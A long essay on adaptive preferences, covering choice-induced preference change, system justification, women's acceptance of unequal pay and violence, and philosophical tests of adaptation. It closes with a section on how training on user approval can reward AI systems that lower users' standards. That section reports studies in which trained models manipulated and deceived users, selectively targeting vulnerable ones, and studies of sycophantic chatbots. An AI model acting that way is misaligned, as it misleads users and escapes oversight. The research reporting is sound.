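People may also come to prefer whatever they are left with. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) taught Harvard students to develop photographs. Each student made two prints of pictures that meant something to them and had to give one up. Some could swap the prints over the next few days, while others had to make a final choice. About three days later, students whose choice was final had grown fonder of the print they kept, relative to the one they gave up, than students who could still swap. Only one student asked to swap, and Gilbert and Ebert excluded that student from the analysis. Other students, asked to predict how they would feel, expected the chance to swap to make no difference.

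Students who knew that their choice was final might have chosen more carefully, so in another experiment Gilbert and Ebert waited until students had chosen before telling them whether they could exchange. Students ranked nine art posters and picked either their third or fourth favorite to take home. Fifteen minutes later, the 14 who could not exchange their poster had moved it up by an average of 0.7 places. The 15 who could exchange it at any time in the next month had hardly moved it. When Gilbert and Ebert described the two versions to other people, most said they would rather have the option to exchange.

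Gilbert and Ebert's explanation is that people look for faults in a thing they can still return and for merits in a thing they have to keep. Something similar may have happened with the patients with permanent colostomies, who became more satisfied while those awaiting a reversal did not. The groups of students were small, and both results only just reached statistical significance. But the students had little reason to pretend to like a poster, so their tastes probably changed slightly.

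The psychologist Kristin Laurin looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. For *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), she surveyed people in the days before and after a new restriction or a political result took effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* (2018) describes her three studies. In San Francisco, people surveyed just after a ban on selling plastic water bottles took effect viewed it more favorably than those surveyed a week earlier. The two groups were made up of different people, so they may have differed to begin with.

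Laurin asked smokers in Ontario twice how much of their smoking they did in parks and on restaurant patios, where a new law was about to ban it. Those who answered again after the ban took effect said they had done less of their smoking there than they first reported. Those who answered again just before the ban did not change their answers. The smokers seem to have played down what they had lost, but they may have wanted to smoke on the patio as much as ever.

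Laurin also surveyed Americans twice before Donald Trump's first inauguration and once in the three days after it. Attitudes toward his presidency became more positive, even among people who had preferred another candidate and people who thought he had performed badly at the ceremony. Three days was too short to learn much about how he would govern. Some people may really have begun to see good in the result. Others may have been resigned to it or felt that a new president deserved a polite answer.

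Such changes can begin before an outcome is settled. In two studies reported in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002), people found a coming political event more desirable when it seemed more likely. The effect also varies with the issue. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, American support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade*, but the Court's decision on same-sex marriage moved opinion less.

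### What a choice reveals and what it changes

The classic evidence that people adjust their preferences to their situation comes from an experiment that Jack Brehm published in 1956 and other researchers have often repeated. People rank a set of items, choose between two that they ranked close together, and then rank the set again. On average, the chosen item moves up and the rejected one moves down. Psychologists call the total movement the spread, and for 50 years they took it as evidence that choosing had changed what people liked.

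Chen and Risen objected in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that a spread will appear even if nobody's preferences change. People's rankings record what they like imperfectly, because they hurry or waver between similar items, so their later choice gives further information about what they liked all along.

Suppose 100 people rank print A seventh and print B ninth. Seventy-five of them prefer A, but the other 25 prefer B and ranked the two carelessly. Everyone then chooses the print they prefer and ranks the prints again more carefully.

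| | People | First ranks of A and B | Choice | Second ranks of A and B | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always preferred A | 75 | 7 and 9 | A | 7 and 9 | 0 |
| Always preferred B | 25 | 7 and 9 | B | 9 and 7 | 4 |

The average spread is 1, although nobody has changed their mind. Many researchers compared people who chose with a control group who ranked the items twice without choosing, and left out anyone who chose the item they had ranked lower. This doesn't solve the problem, because in the example it removes the 25 people who preferred B from the first group but leaves people like them in the control group. A would then appear to do better among the people who chose, though again nobody's preferences had changed.

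Chen and Risen tested this with 80 students, who ranked 15 art prints. Half of them chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints before ranking the set again, and the other half chose afterward. The average spread was 2.20 places when the choice came first and 1.75 when it came last. A choice made after the second ranking cannot have changed it, so most of the usual effect seems to come from choices revealing preferences people already had.

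The remaining difference of 0.45 places could easily be due to chance. But with 40 people in each group, the margin of error runs from about −0.9 to 1.8 places, so the experiment could not rule out a moderate effect of choosing. Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that Chen and Risen's general mathematical proof was incorrect as stated, though it holds in a particular case. The example above does not depend on that proof, and the practical problem remains.

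Researchers have since redesigned the experiment to remove the problem. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 of these redesigned studies, with 2,191 participants in total, and found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), with no sign that unpublished null results explained it. An experiment of Chen and Risen's size would miss an effect this large more than half the time.

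Researchers can avoid the objection by having people choose blind. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, people rated vacation destinations before and after a choice that their existing preferences could not have guided, and their ratings still changed. Gilbert and Ebert's poster experiment also largely avoids the objection, because everyone chose before learning whether the choice was final, so the choices reflected existing preferences about equally in both groups.

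Other tests have failed. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) reports a large preregistered experiment on decisions involving risk, in which choosing an option did not make people prefer it. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, 39 laboratories had 4,898 people write essays. Dissonance theory predicts that people who freely agree to argue against their own opinion will shift toward what they wrote more than people given little choice. Attitudes did shift more after such an essay than after a neutral one, but the amount of choice made no significant difference. Perhaps people persuaded themselves by thinking of arguments.

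Choosing a poster or a vacation probably makes people like it a little more. This modestly supports Elster's mechanism, but such choices are very different from a woman's acceptance of lower wages, since she never chose those wages and they affect her every day.

### Whether disadvantaged groups defend the system

People who cannot change an unfair arrangement may not only want less but also decide that the arrangement is fair. System justification theory holds that people are motivated to see their society as legitimate. In 2003, John Jost and colleagues used the theory to predict that the people a system treats worst may defend it most. This prediction is now called the status-legitimacy hypothesis.

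The reasoning again comes from cognitive dissonance theory. A rich man can think well of himself, his group and his society without conflict, but a poor man who thinks well of himself and his group has to explain why society gives them so little. He can resolve the conflict by deciding that society is fair.

Early findings from American surveys supported the hypothesis. Low-income respondents and African Americans were more likely than others to consider economic inequality legitimate and necessary, and to accept limits on citizens' right to criticize the government. Poorer Latinos trusted government officials more than richer Latinos did.

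Larger tests mostly failed to support the hypothesis. *Do the disadvantaged legitimize the social system?* (Brandt, 2013) used two long-running American surveys and the World Values Survey, with 151,794 respondents in total. In most comparisons, disadvantaged people saw the system as less legitimate than advantaged people did, or the two groups barely differed. Dissonance should be stronger in countries with more civil liberties, where people seem freer to object, but Brandt found little or no support for this either.

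In *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries*, Brandt, Kuppens and colleagues (2020) looked for conditions in which the prediction might hold. They surveyed 12,788 people in 30 countries and examined eight possible influences, including self-esteem, inequality and how stable the social order seemed. People who placed themselves higher in society generally saw it as more legitimate. Some conditions weakened this pattern, but none reversed it.

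Later work mostly agrees. *A cross-cultural test of competing hypotheses about system justification* (Valdes, Liu and colleagues, 2024) covered 24,009 people in 42 countries and found that those with higher socioeconomic status defended the system more. A survey of 48,802 people in 28 countries had seemed to show the opposite where inequality was extreme. *Re-Examining Buchel et al.'s (2021) Test of the Status Legitimacy Hypothesis* (Owuamalam, Caricati and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the same data and often found more support for the system among high-status people even in very unequal societies, though inequality sometimes narrowed the gap.

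Fear of speaking openly cannot easily explain these results. If poor people hid their anger from interviewers, the surveys would overstate their support, and the true gap would be wider.

A few findings still favor the theory. In *Moderators of intergroup evaluation in disadvantaged groups*, which drew on 715,721 online participants, members of disadvantaged groups tended to favor the other group on implicit association tests. These tests measure how quickly people pair groups with good or bad words, so politeness is an unlikely explanation. But a person may be quick to pair a group with good words because she knows her society admires it, whether or not she shares that view.

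Survey questions about ideals can mislead too. A cleaner who agrees that hard work should bring success may be criticizing her society rather than defending it. *The Meaning and Role of Ideology in System Justification and Resistance* (2013) found that Americans of every status endorsed such ideals more to promote a better system than to justify the existing one. Low-status people were more likely to see a gap between the ideals and the results.

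The evidence refutes the claim that the worst-off are usually the system's strongest defenders, but it does not rule out that they have partly adapted to their situation. Suppose a laborer rates the fairness of his society 4 out of 10 and his employer rates it 7, but the laborer would have rated it 2 if he had known how laborers live elsewhere. He has come to accept much that he would otherwise consider unfair, but a survey would show only that he is more critical than his employer.

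### Job satisfaction and wife-beating

British women in the early 1990s had worse jobs than men by most objective standards, but they were more satisfied with them. Using a large British survey, the economist Andrew Clark found in *Job satisfaction and gender* (1997) that the kinds of jobs women did, what they valued in a job, and differences in who went out to work did not explain the gap. He argued that women were more satisfied because they expected less. As evidence, he found that the gap disappeared among young people, the highly educated, professionals and people in mostly male workplaces, groups in which women's expectations were probably closer to men's.

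A person can have low expectations without having adaptive preferences. A secretary who expected a bad boss and got a decent one may be pleased with her job and still want her male colleague's salary. Her satisfaction shows how the job compares with what she expected. To learn whether her wants had shrunk, someone would have to ask her what she would choose if more were available.

Survey answers about domestic violence are even harder to interpret. In India's National Family Health Survey of 2019–21, 45% of women agreed that a husband is justified in beating his wife for at least one of seven reasons, such as going out without telling him or neglecting the children. A woman who agrees may believe this herself, may be describing what her neighbors accept, or may be giving a safe answer because her mother-in-law is in the next room.

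Some of these women may have come to accept violence because they could not escape it. But 44% of men also agreed, and they were not adapting to abuse by a husband. Both sexes may have learned the same rule while growing up. Accepting the rule does not mean that a woman minds the violence less. Vasanti, for example, found her husband's abuse painful throughout the years she put up with it. After she left him, she began helping other battered women report their cases to the police.

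### When new information or options arrive

If people in poor circumstances want little because they know of little else, their wants should grow when they see alternatives. The women Nussbaum met in Andhra Pradesh seem to fit this pattern. When she asked what the government program had changed most, they answered almost in unison that they were cleaner now. They had started washing more often and protecting their food from flies.

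This is only testimony, and people who answer in unison may be repeating what the program taught them. The women's new habits and their protests to the local government are better evidence, since both took effort. But the program had also taught them that their water and food could make them ill, so they may always have wanted to be healthy and only now have learned what that required.

In *The Power of TV* (2009), Robert Jensen and Emily Oster used surveys of women in 180 Indian villages between 2001 and 2003, when 21 of the villages got cable television for the first time. Cable brought serials about city families, in which women often had more education and freedom than the viewers did. After it arrived, women in those villages became less likely to call wife-beating acceptable or to prefer sons, relative to women elsewhere. They also reported more say over their own lives.

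Cable companies did not choose villages at random, so growing wealth or better roads might have brought both television and new attitudes. Jensen and Oster found no sign that attitudes in the villages that got cable were already changing faster before it arrived, which makes that explanation less likely.

It is harder to tell whether the women's wants had changed. Television did not give them new jobs or make it easier to leave a violent husband, so any change came mainly from what they saw. Some may have stopped believing that wives deserve beatings. Others may have objected all along and discovered that a respectable woman could say so, or learned which answer an educated interviewer would approve of. Jensen and Oster also found that women had fewer births after cable arrived, and found signs that more young children went to school. A wish to please the interviewer would not explain those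 changes.

A cleaner test comes from India, which has reserved a third of village council leadership positions for women since 1993. In West Bengal, the authorities chose the villages at random. Lori Beaman, Esther Duflo and colleagues compared 495 villages there in *Female Leadership Raises Aspirations and Educational Attainment for Girls* (2012). Parents generally had higher ambitions for their sons than for their daughters, but this gap was 20% smaller in villages that had reserved the post for a woman in two successive elections than in villages that had never reserved it. The gap between adolescent boys' and girls' own ambitions was 32% smaller.

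Girls in these villages had also caught up with boys in schooling and spent less time on housework, so their lives had changed as well as their answers. Beaman and colleagues found no sign that young women's job opportunities had improved, and concluded that the leaders had mainly served as role models. It seems more likely that many girls had never seriously considered a career, or had thought it pointless to hope for one, than that they had tried for one, failed and decided it wasn't worth having.

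Nussbaum quotes Lila Datania, a vegetable vendor in Ahmedabad who made videos for other poor women. Datania explains that when poor women see a health worker like themselves on the screen, they become confident that they can learn the work too. Some of them may have wanted to do such work for years without thinking it worth mentioning.

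## Telling harmful adaptation from sound adjustment

If a girl in West Bengal starts to hope for a career after a woman has led her village council, she was probably worse off when she hoped for less. But people also adjust their wants to their circumstances in harmless ways. Small children who want to fly like birds soon give up the wish, and few of us think they lose anything by it. Philosophers have looked for a feature that separates the preferences we should distrust from the rest. *Adaptation and illness severity* lists three reasons writers have given for disregarding adaptive preferences: that they are irrational, that they undermine autonomy, and that counting them would make the distribution of resources unjust. A preference can be open to one of these objections but not the others, which is partly why the debate has been hard to settle.

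### How the preference arose

Elster judges preferences only by how they formed. He distrusts those that formed without the person's control or awareness, as the fox's did in the fable of the sour grapes. LibreTexts points out that his account does not refer to an objective idea of well-being. His practical test is that if I want to do something, and am free both to do it and not to do it, necessity cannot have shaped my want.

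This approach is attractive because it does not require a critic to say what a good life contains. For example, we can fault the fox's thinking without knowing whether grapes are good for foxes.

Nussbaum objects that the test condemns far too much. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and other children want to be basketball stars. Most of them find that they can't and, like the fox, stop wanting it without deciding to. They are probably better off. Elster suggests measuring people's autonomy by how many things they want to do but are not free to do, since such wants show that their preferences have not shrunk. On that measure, a short man of 50 who still longs to play professional basketball is more autonomous than one who gave up that wish and took up the piano.

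Begon's *Disability, Rationality, and Justice* describes Ben Colburn's attempt to repair the account. Colburn distrusts a preference only if the person could not accept its real cause as her reason once she knew about it. A woman who gave up a childhood ambition because she lacked the talent can learn this and remain happy with her career. But suppose she gave up science because a sexist teacher kept undermining her. She doesn't believe that women are unfit for science, so she can't accept the teacher's treatment as her reason and has to find another or reconsider.

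Colburn's version handles the opera singer case, but some people we might worry about pass its test. A woman who has absorbed a complete set of sexist beliefs could learn exactly why she takes no interest in voting and agree with the reason. Begon also mentions women who choose genital cutting after careful thought because they need it to marry, and need marriage for economic security. Their reasoning is sound, but they have to choose from bad options.

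### What the preference gives up

Nussbaum concludes that we need an account of basic goods, the things people have a right to. These include equal pay and freedom from violence but not flight, so a woman who stops wanting equal pay gives up something she has a right to, while a child who stops wanting to fly does not. Elster's examples fit this account better than his theory does. He admires the discontent of the industrial revolution, which Nussbaum thinks was valuable because the workers were holding out for political equality and a decent standard of living.

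This approach also allows for degrees. Vasanti hated her husband's violence while she put up with it, so Nussbaum considers her a little freer than Jayamma, who accepted unequal pay and all the housework. Neither woman saw herself as a citizen whose rights other people were violating. Nussbaum thinks that people in Jayamma's position have to recognize first that their situation is bad and then that they have a right to a better one.

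Somebody has to decide what belongs on Nussbaum's list, as with any objective list, and she acknowledges that critics accuse feminists like her of telling women what to want. She answers partly that governments should make the basic goods available and leave people free not to use them. She also gives people's desires some weight of their own. She thinks it would be implausible to pursue good nutrition for the women in Andhra Pradesh regardless of whether they wanted it, and she expects her list to largely agree with what informed people desire.

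If so, perhaps information is enough without the list. The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed counting only the desires that would survive repeated, vivid reflection on the facts, with no appeal to values or to anyone's prestige. He thought this would remove an aversion to marrying someone of another race, because people acquire it from their culture and not from experience. Nussbaum replies that people also acquire a love of free speech and a concern for the poor from their culture. Another of Brandt's cases is a wealthy man who grew up poor in the Depression and still eats stale bread to save money. To call his wish to save exaggerated, we need some idea of how much saving is reasonable, and the facts alone do not supply one.

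Nussbaum's approach has a similar difficulty with disability. Anyone who calls a deaf woman's contentment adaptive in this sense must already believe that deafness deprives her of a basic good, which is the point in dispute.

### Whether better conditions would change it

Serene Khader is suspicious of a preference if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing and the person formed it in bad conditions and would probably give it up in better ones. She rejects accounts based on autonomy partly because, as Begon reports, they seem to assume that deprived people reflect less than everyone else. On Khader's approach, a woman's preference can be a poor guide to her good even if she has thought hard about her situation and made the best of it. The women in Andhra Pradesh, who would not go back to their old way of living, are a good example.

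However, people also form their new preferences in response to the options they have. A woman who moves from the country to the city may come to prefer the city. If this change discredits her earlier preference for the country, then changing her mind again after moving back would discredit her preference for the city. Khader can reasonably answer that some conditions are better for people than others because they allow health and education, but this answer again relies on a view about what is good for people.

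A preference may be the right one to act on now even if it would change under better conditions. Begon imagines a disabled person who decides against university because universities tend to exclude people like her, but who would like to attend an accessible one. Her decision is a good guide to her well-being as things stand, but not to what society owes her. A government would be making a serious mistake if it concluded from such decisions that disabled people don't want higher education.

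A deaf man, by contrast, may have stopped wanting music for reasons he would reject if he knew them, so his lack of interest is a doubtful guide to his well-being. But Begon sees no injustice if he has access to other kinds of beauty, because justice does not require society to provide every kind. She concludes that we cannot sort preferences into adaptive and sound ones once and for all, because a preference may be reliable for one purpose and not for another.

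### Whether adaptation matters at all

Dale Dorsey has called adaptive preferences a red herring. He argues that a preference's being adaptive does not explain what is wrong with relying on it. Suppose Jayamma accepts lower pay because she has no alternative, and a second woman accepts it because the owner has talked her into it. If the lower pay is bad for Jayamma, it is bad for the second woman too, although only Jayamma has adapted. The would-be opera singer has also adapted, yet she is fine. So something else must make the low pay harmful, such as the lost income, a false belief, or another unmet want. Vasanti, for instance, wanted the violence to end all along, so a desire theory can explain why she was badly off without mentioning adaptation.

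Even so, the history of a preference can matter as evidence. A thermometer beside a radiator may show the right temperature, but we have a reason to check it. If Jayamma would have accepted any wage the kiln offered, we learn little about this wage from her acceptance. It seems most useful to treat adaptation as a reason to look for a problem rather than as the problem itself, and Dorsey could agree with that.

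Mitchell (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences, Adapted Preferences*, defends patients on similar lines. A man who can no longer climb stairs and comes to prefer a ground-floor apartment has an adapted preference, one that changed with his circumstances. Mitchell argues that none of the main accounts of adaptive preferences shows that patients' adapted preferences are irrational, and that health policy should therefore not discount them. Much of what patients do is the ordinary human response to a changed environment. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* makes the related argument that social scientists have treated adaptation of feelings too much like the dulling of a sense, when it also involves judgment, ways of coping, and features of a person's surroundings.

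Coast, Bailey and Orlando collected accounts of how people with terminal conditions had adapted. Unlike the fox, who denies that he has lost anything, most of these patients were fully aware of the health and abilities they had lost, even though they had often made a positive choice to accept their condition. Most still compared themselves with healthy people.

Mitchell's argument is less convincing as a defense of every adapted patient. *The role of adaptation to disability and disease in health state valuation* suggests that people have conflicting feelings about adaptation because it has several elements. One patient may have learned new skills, while another may have come to expect very little. "A response to a changed environment" describes both patients, as well as Jayamma.

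### Barnes's challenge

If adaptation were reason enough to dismiss a person's satisfaction, we could dismiss anyone's, because everyone grows up with some options closed and forms preferences that suit the life they have. Suppose a blind woman says that she is happy and would not choose to see, and her doctor replies that she has merely adapted. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes asks what would stop someone from giving the same reply to a gay man who is happy to be gay, or to a woman who is happy to be a woman.

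Barnes concludes that the doctor needs independent evidence that blindness is bad for people, not just a strong feeling that it must be. Such feelings can be mistaken. In the 1950s, for example, most people thought it was common sense that being gay was worse than being straight. Barnes draws on Miranda Fricker's idea of testimonial injustice, in which a listener gives a speaker too little credit because of a prejudice against the speaker's group. Someone who believes nondisabled people about their own happiness, but not disabled people about theirs, may be committing this injustice.

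Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with “You Say You're Happy, but ... ” Reasoning?*, sets out a reply for the doctor. The doctor can say that she explains satisfaction away only where a condition really is bad, and that being gay or female is not. A bigot could apply the same reasoning to gay people, but this doesn't make it wrong in the cases where she uses it. The logic is fair, but it helps her only if she has grounds for thinking that blindness is bad. If her grounds are that it seems obvious, she still hasn't answered Barnes's challenge.

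Marsh also challenges Barnes's argument by applying it to hermits. Some hermits do not want relationships with other people and say their lives are no worse without them. Many of us doubt this but would struggle to prove them wrong. A hermit could point out, as Barnes does, that common sense has often been wrong about minorities. So either we believe the hermit, or the bad record of common sense is not enough to settle who is right. One could also accept the hermit's point in part and become less confident that hermits are missing something.

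A more important limit is how much people can know from their own experience. Marsh thinks that we should generally believe a deaf woman who says that she is happy and values being deaf. But if she says that she would have been no happier with hearing, she is comparing her life with one she has not lived. Marsh does the same when he says that he would have been less happy as a lawyer in Australia, and so does a hearing man who is sure that he would be miserable if he were deaf. If the deaf woman says that disabled people in general are no worse off, she is speaking for others, some of whom disagree. Ellen Painter Dollar, who has a brittle-bone disorder, has written that she doesn't hate her life but does hate her disability.

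These replies limit what testimony can prove, but they do not justify the doctor's dismissal, and Marsh in the end strengthens Barnes's challenge. The psychological processes that supposedly deceive disabled people operate in everyone. Nondisabled people also fall ill, fail to get much of what they want and lose people they love, and most of them still say life is good. A skeptic who thinks adaptation hides the truth from disabled people should also wonder what it hides from her. She could consistently distrust everyone's satisfaction, but that would not show that disabled people are worse off than she is.

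Showing that the blind woman has adapted could at most cancel her testimony; it could not show that she is badly off. Suppose that 80% of people with good lives say they are satisfied, and so do 40% of people with bad lives. A satisfied answer then doubles the odds that a life is good. If adaptation led 80% of people with bad lives to say they are satisfied too, a satisfied answer would leave the odds unchanged.

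There is also good evidence that adaptation is not this powerful. Disabled people's ratings fall when the disability begins, and they are lower for more severe disabilities. If adaptation completely determined the ratings, they would not vary like this. The ratings therefore contain information, including about losses, so anyone who trusts them should accept both Hiller's finding of a lower average and the finding that most disabled people live well.

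Marsh adds that we have a moral reason to listen to people about their own lives, because wrongly disbelieving them is hurtful and disrespectful. He accepts, though, that an overly positive picture of disability could lead to disabled people losing support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proposes that, whatever tests we use, we apply them to disability just as we would to other major changes, such as emigrating, marrying or having a child.

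### Five questions that evidence can answer

Each of these positions points to something that researchers could check about a particular person or group.

**Does the person know the relevant facts?** If a contented man has dangerously high blood pressure, someone can tell him and ask whether he is still content. This question can fail to detect harmful adaptation in people who know the facts and accept them. Jayamma knew that the men earned more for lighter work. On Nussbaum's account, she lacked the idea that this wronged her.

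**Do moods sampled through the day agree with the overall rating?** If a woman rates her marriage 8 out of 10 but is tense whenever her husband is home, we have a reason to doubt the 8. Barnes similarly proposes distrusting preferences that show "a clear disconnect" from the rest of a person's life, including what makes her anxious or afraid. Begon objects that many women who have absorbed everyday sexism feel no such distress, and that choices people are glad of can be stressful. Agreement between moods and the rating doesn't prove that a person is doing well, either. Dialysis patients had nearly normal moods, yet in other studies many patients would have given up years of life for a cure.

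**What do people who have lived in both conditions prefer, and does the answer depend on which came last?** John Stuart Mill relied on this test when he argued that people who had tried both liberty and its absence would prefer liberty. The order matters because people may simply favor their current condition, as current and former colostomy patients seemed to. Suppose one group has moved from the country to the city and another from the city to the country. If each group prefers where it lives now, separate studies of the two would find clear but opposite preferences. If both groups prefer the city, the order of their moves cannot be the reason.

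Researchers seldom have both groups, because few people recover from conditions such as a severed spinal cord. The comparison can also confuse the value of a condition with the disruption of changing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that losing a disability through treatment can disrupt a life as much as acquiring one. A man who gains his sight at 50 might regret it even if he would have been glad to be born sighted.

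**Does the preference survive real access to the alternative?** This question tests Khader's prediction. A university place doesn't count as real access if the student can't get into the building. Begon notes that some disabled people refuse cures that doctors offer them. Refusing an actual offer is much stronger evidence than saying one would refuse. The test can mislead when the offer comes too late, since a woman of 60 may sensibly decline the schooling that would have changed her life at ten. It can also mislead when people accept an offer only because their family or an official expects them to.

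**Do health, safety or survival suffer while satisfaction holds?** Records of deaths and injuries do not depend on people's expectations, but they leave out most of what people care about. A healthy woman can still be underpaid, for example. Some people also knowingly accept danger for something they value, like a nurse who works through an epidemic. More specific survey questions can capture some of what these records miss. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* reports that only 21% of respondents in the French survey of people with locked-in syndrome spent most of the day on activities they considered important, though most counted as happy.

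The table applies the five questions to three cases from the research on adaptation.

| Question | Widows in Singur, 1944 | Long-term wheelchair user | Household in a new house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the facts? | Data missing | Yes about life with the disability; less so about life without it, if disabled from birth | Yes, about both homes |
| Moods agree with the rating? | Data missing | Data missing; dialysis patients' moods were nearly normal, but that is a different condition | Data missing |
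| Preference after living in both? | Data missing | Partly known: satisfaction usually falls at onset and recovers in part, but few people move back, so the effect of order is unknown | Data missing; every family moved in the same direction |
| Survives real access? | Data missing | Mostly missing: some disabled people refuse cures, but many have none to refuse | Data missing; nobody offered to swap the old home back |
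| Health, safety or survival suffer? | Probably, since Indian widows tend to lack food and care, but data on these women are missing | Varies with the condition; pain and untreated illness need checking | Probably not, but data on the state of the houses are missing |

The widows are the most famous example of adaptation, but the table supports almost no certain conclusions about them. Nussbaum reports that none of them called her health "indifferent" and, following Sen, interprets this as quiet acceptance of a bad fate. Since there are other possible explanations, their answers justify examining women like them but are weak evidence for any claim about what deprived people want.

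The gaps matter less for the wheelchair user. We believe that our neighbors are happy without sampling their moods, and nothing in her column is a reason to hold her to a stricter standard.

In the household's case, satisfaction faded while the benefit probably remained, which is the reverse of what Sen feared. This case would also be the easiest to resolve, because researchers could ask families who have lived in their new houses for three years how much money it would take for them to move back into their old ones.

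## Contentment when AI systems shape what people want

Hunger, poverty and injury can change how people describe their lives, but only as a side effect. Nobody designed the Bengal famine, for example, to make widows say they were well. When a company trains an AI system on its users' ratings, by contrast, the training selects for whatever raises those ratings, and the system talks directly to the people who give them. The system may get better ratings by helping users more, but also by changing what they believe, expect or want.

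### How training on approval can reward changing the user

The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude first learn to predict text by training on an enormous amount of writing. People then rate or compare a model's answers, and engineers often train a second model, called a preference model, to predict those judgments. The engineers then adjust the chatbot to give more answers that the preference model scores highly. Companies now also use other material, such as examples generated from written principles, but human feedback is still central, as Sharma, McCain and colleagues explain in *Who's in Charge?* (2026).

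A rating shows that a user was pleased, but not why. Suppose Maria asks a chatbot for help with her household budget and rates the help from 0 to 10. As with Ana and Ben, the two people with the same spinal injury, her rating equals 5 plus the quality of the help minus the standard she judges it by.

| Chatbot | Quality of help | Maria's standard | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on ratings | 5 | 6 | 4 |
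| Gives better advice | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Gives the same advice but lowers her standard | 5 | 3 | 7 |

The last chatbot gets the best ratings, although it helps Maria no more than the untrained one. It might tell her that her budget is already excellent, or that nobody on her income could do better. If engineers try many variations and keep whichever scores highest, they will keep this one without meaning to lower her standard.

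The timing of Maria's ratings affects which answers training rewards. If she rates each answer as it arrives, flattery raises her ratings immediately. A slow fall in her expectations would raise her later ratings too, but training would reinforce the later answers, not the ones that lowered her expectations. Training on a longer-term measure, such as how satisfied she is after three months, is a natural way to discourage flattery because it gives her time to notice bad advice. But it also lets training reward answers that gradually change her, including by lowering her expectations.

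AI models can also learn through training to target the people who are easiest to change. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

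Suppose 100 users each rate an honest chatbot 6, and manipulation would raise two users' ratings to 9 but lower everyone else's to 4. Manipulating all 100 would cut the average to 4.1, but manipulating only those two would raise it to 6.06. Even this tiny gain can be enough for training to teach the chatbot to manipulate just those two, and a company that checked a random sample of conversations would probably miss the manipulation.

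Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real ones, and companies don't train on raw approval alone. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, tested a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 prompts written to draw out answers that could mislead users or take over their decisions. Selecting the answers the preference model scored highest did not make such answers much more or less common.

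### Flattering advice

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured it in 11 language models, which endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 online forum posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not in the wrong in 51% of these cases.

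Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people read about a quarrel and a chatbot's verdict on it. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds of conversation. The researchers randomly assigned each of these 800 people a chatbot that took their side or one that did not.

In the live experiment, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a 7-point scale than the other group did. They were also half a point less willing to apologize, put things right or change their own behavior. Yet they rated the quality of the chatbot's responses 9% higher and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. The two groups were about equally likely to call their chatbot objective or fair. Like someone with undiagnosed high blood pressure, people in the sycophantic group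 lacked a fact relevant to their ratings.

However, the comparison exaggerates the effect of flattery. Cheng and colleagues instructed the second chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so they compared a supportive chatbot with a critical one rather than a neutral one. The conflicts in the live experiment were also ambiguous, so some of the people who became surer of themselves may have been right.

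In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks, or had no chatbot. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt better and more understood after their conversations. But their satisfaction with their real-world social life averaged 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, even though they spent just as much time with other people.

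People's standards seem to have changed. With the neutral chatbot, people felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the chatbot, but with the sycophantic one the gap was only 0.13. Deprivation tends to lower people's standards, but here an easy source of sympathy may have led people to expect more from their friends, who get tired and sometimes disagree. The difference of 0.19 points is small, and this measure was preregistered as exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated.

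In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots without labels and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say it understood them best, while those who picked the challenging one were more likely to praise its objectivity. Almost half chose one of the other two chatbots, so a company that trained a single chatbot on the majority's choice would give many users a product they consider worse.

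### How users rated real conversations

To study chatbots in ordinary use rather than in experiments, Sharma and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, using software that summarizes conversations without showing them to researchers. They looked for conversations that might leave users with false beliefs, lead them to make moral judgments that were not really their own, or lead them to act against their values.

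Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the chatbot confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle involved a moderate or severe case of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

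Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This is a correlation, and people who want their suspicions confirmed may simply rate generously. Nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer to the same question.

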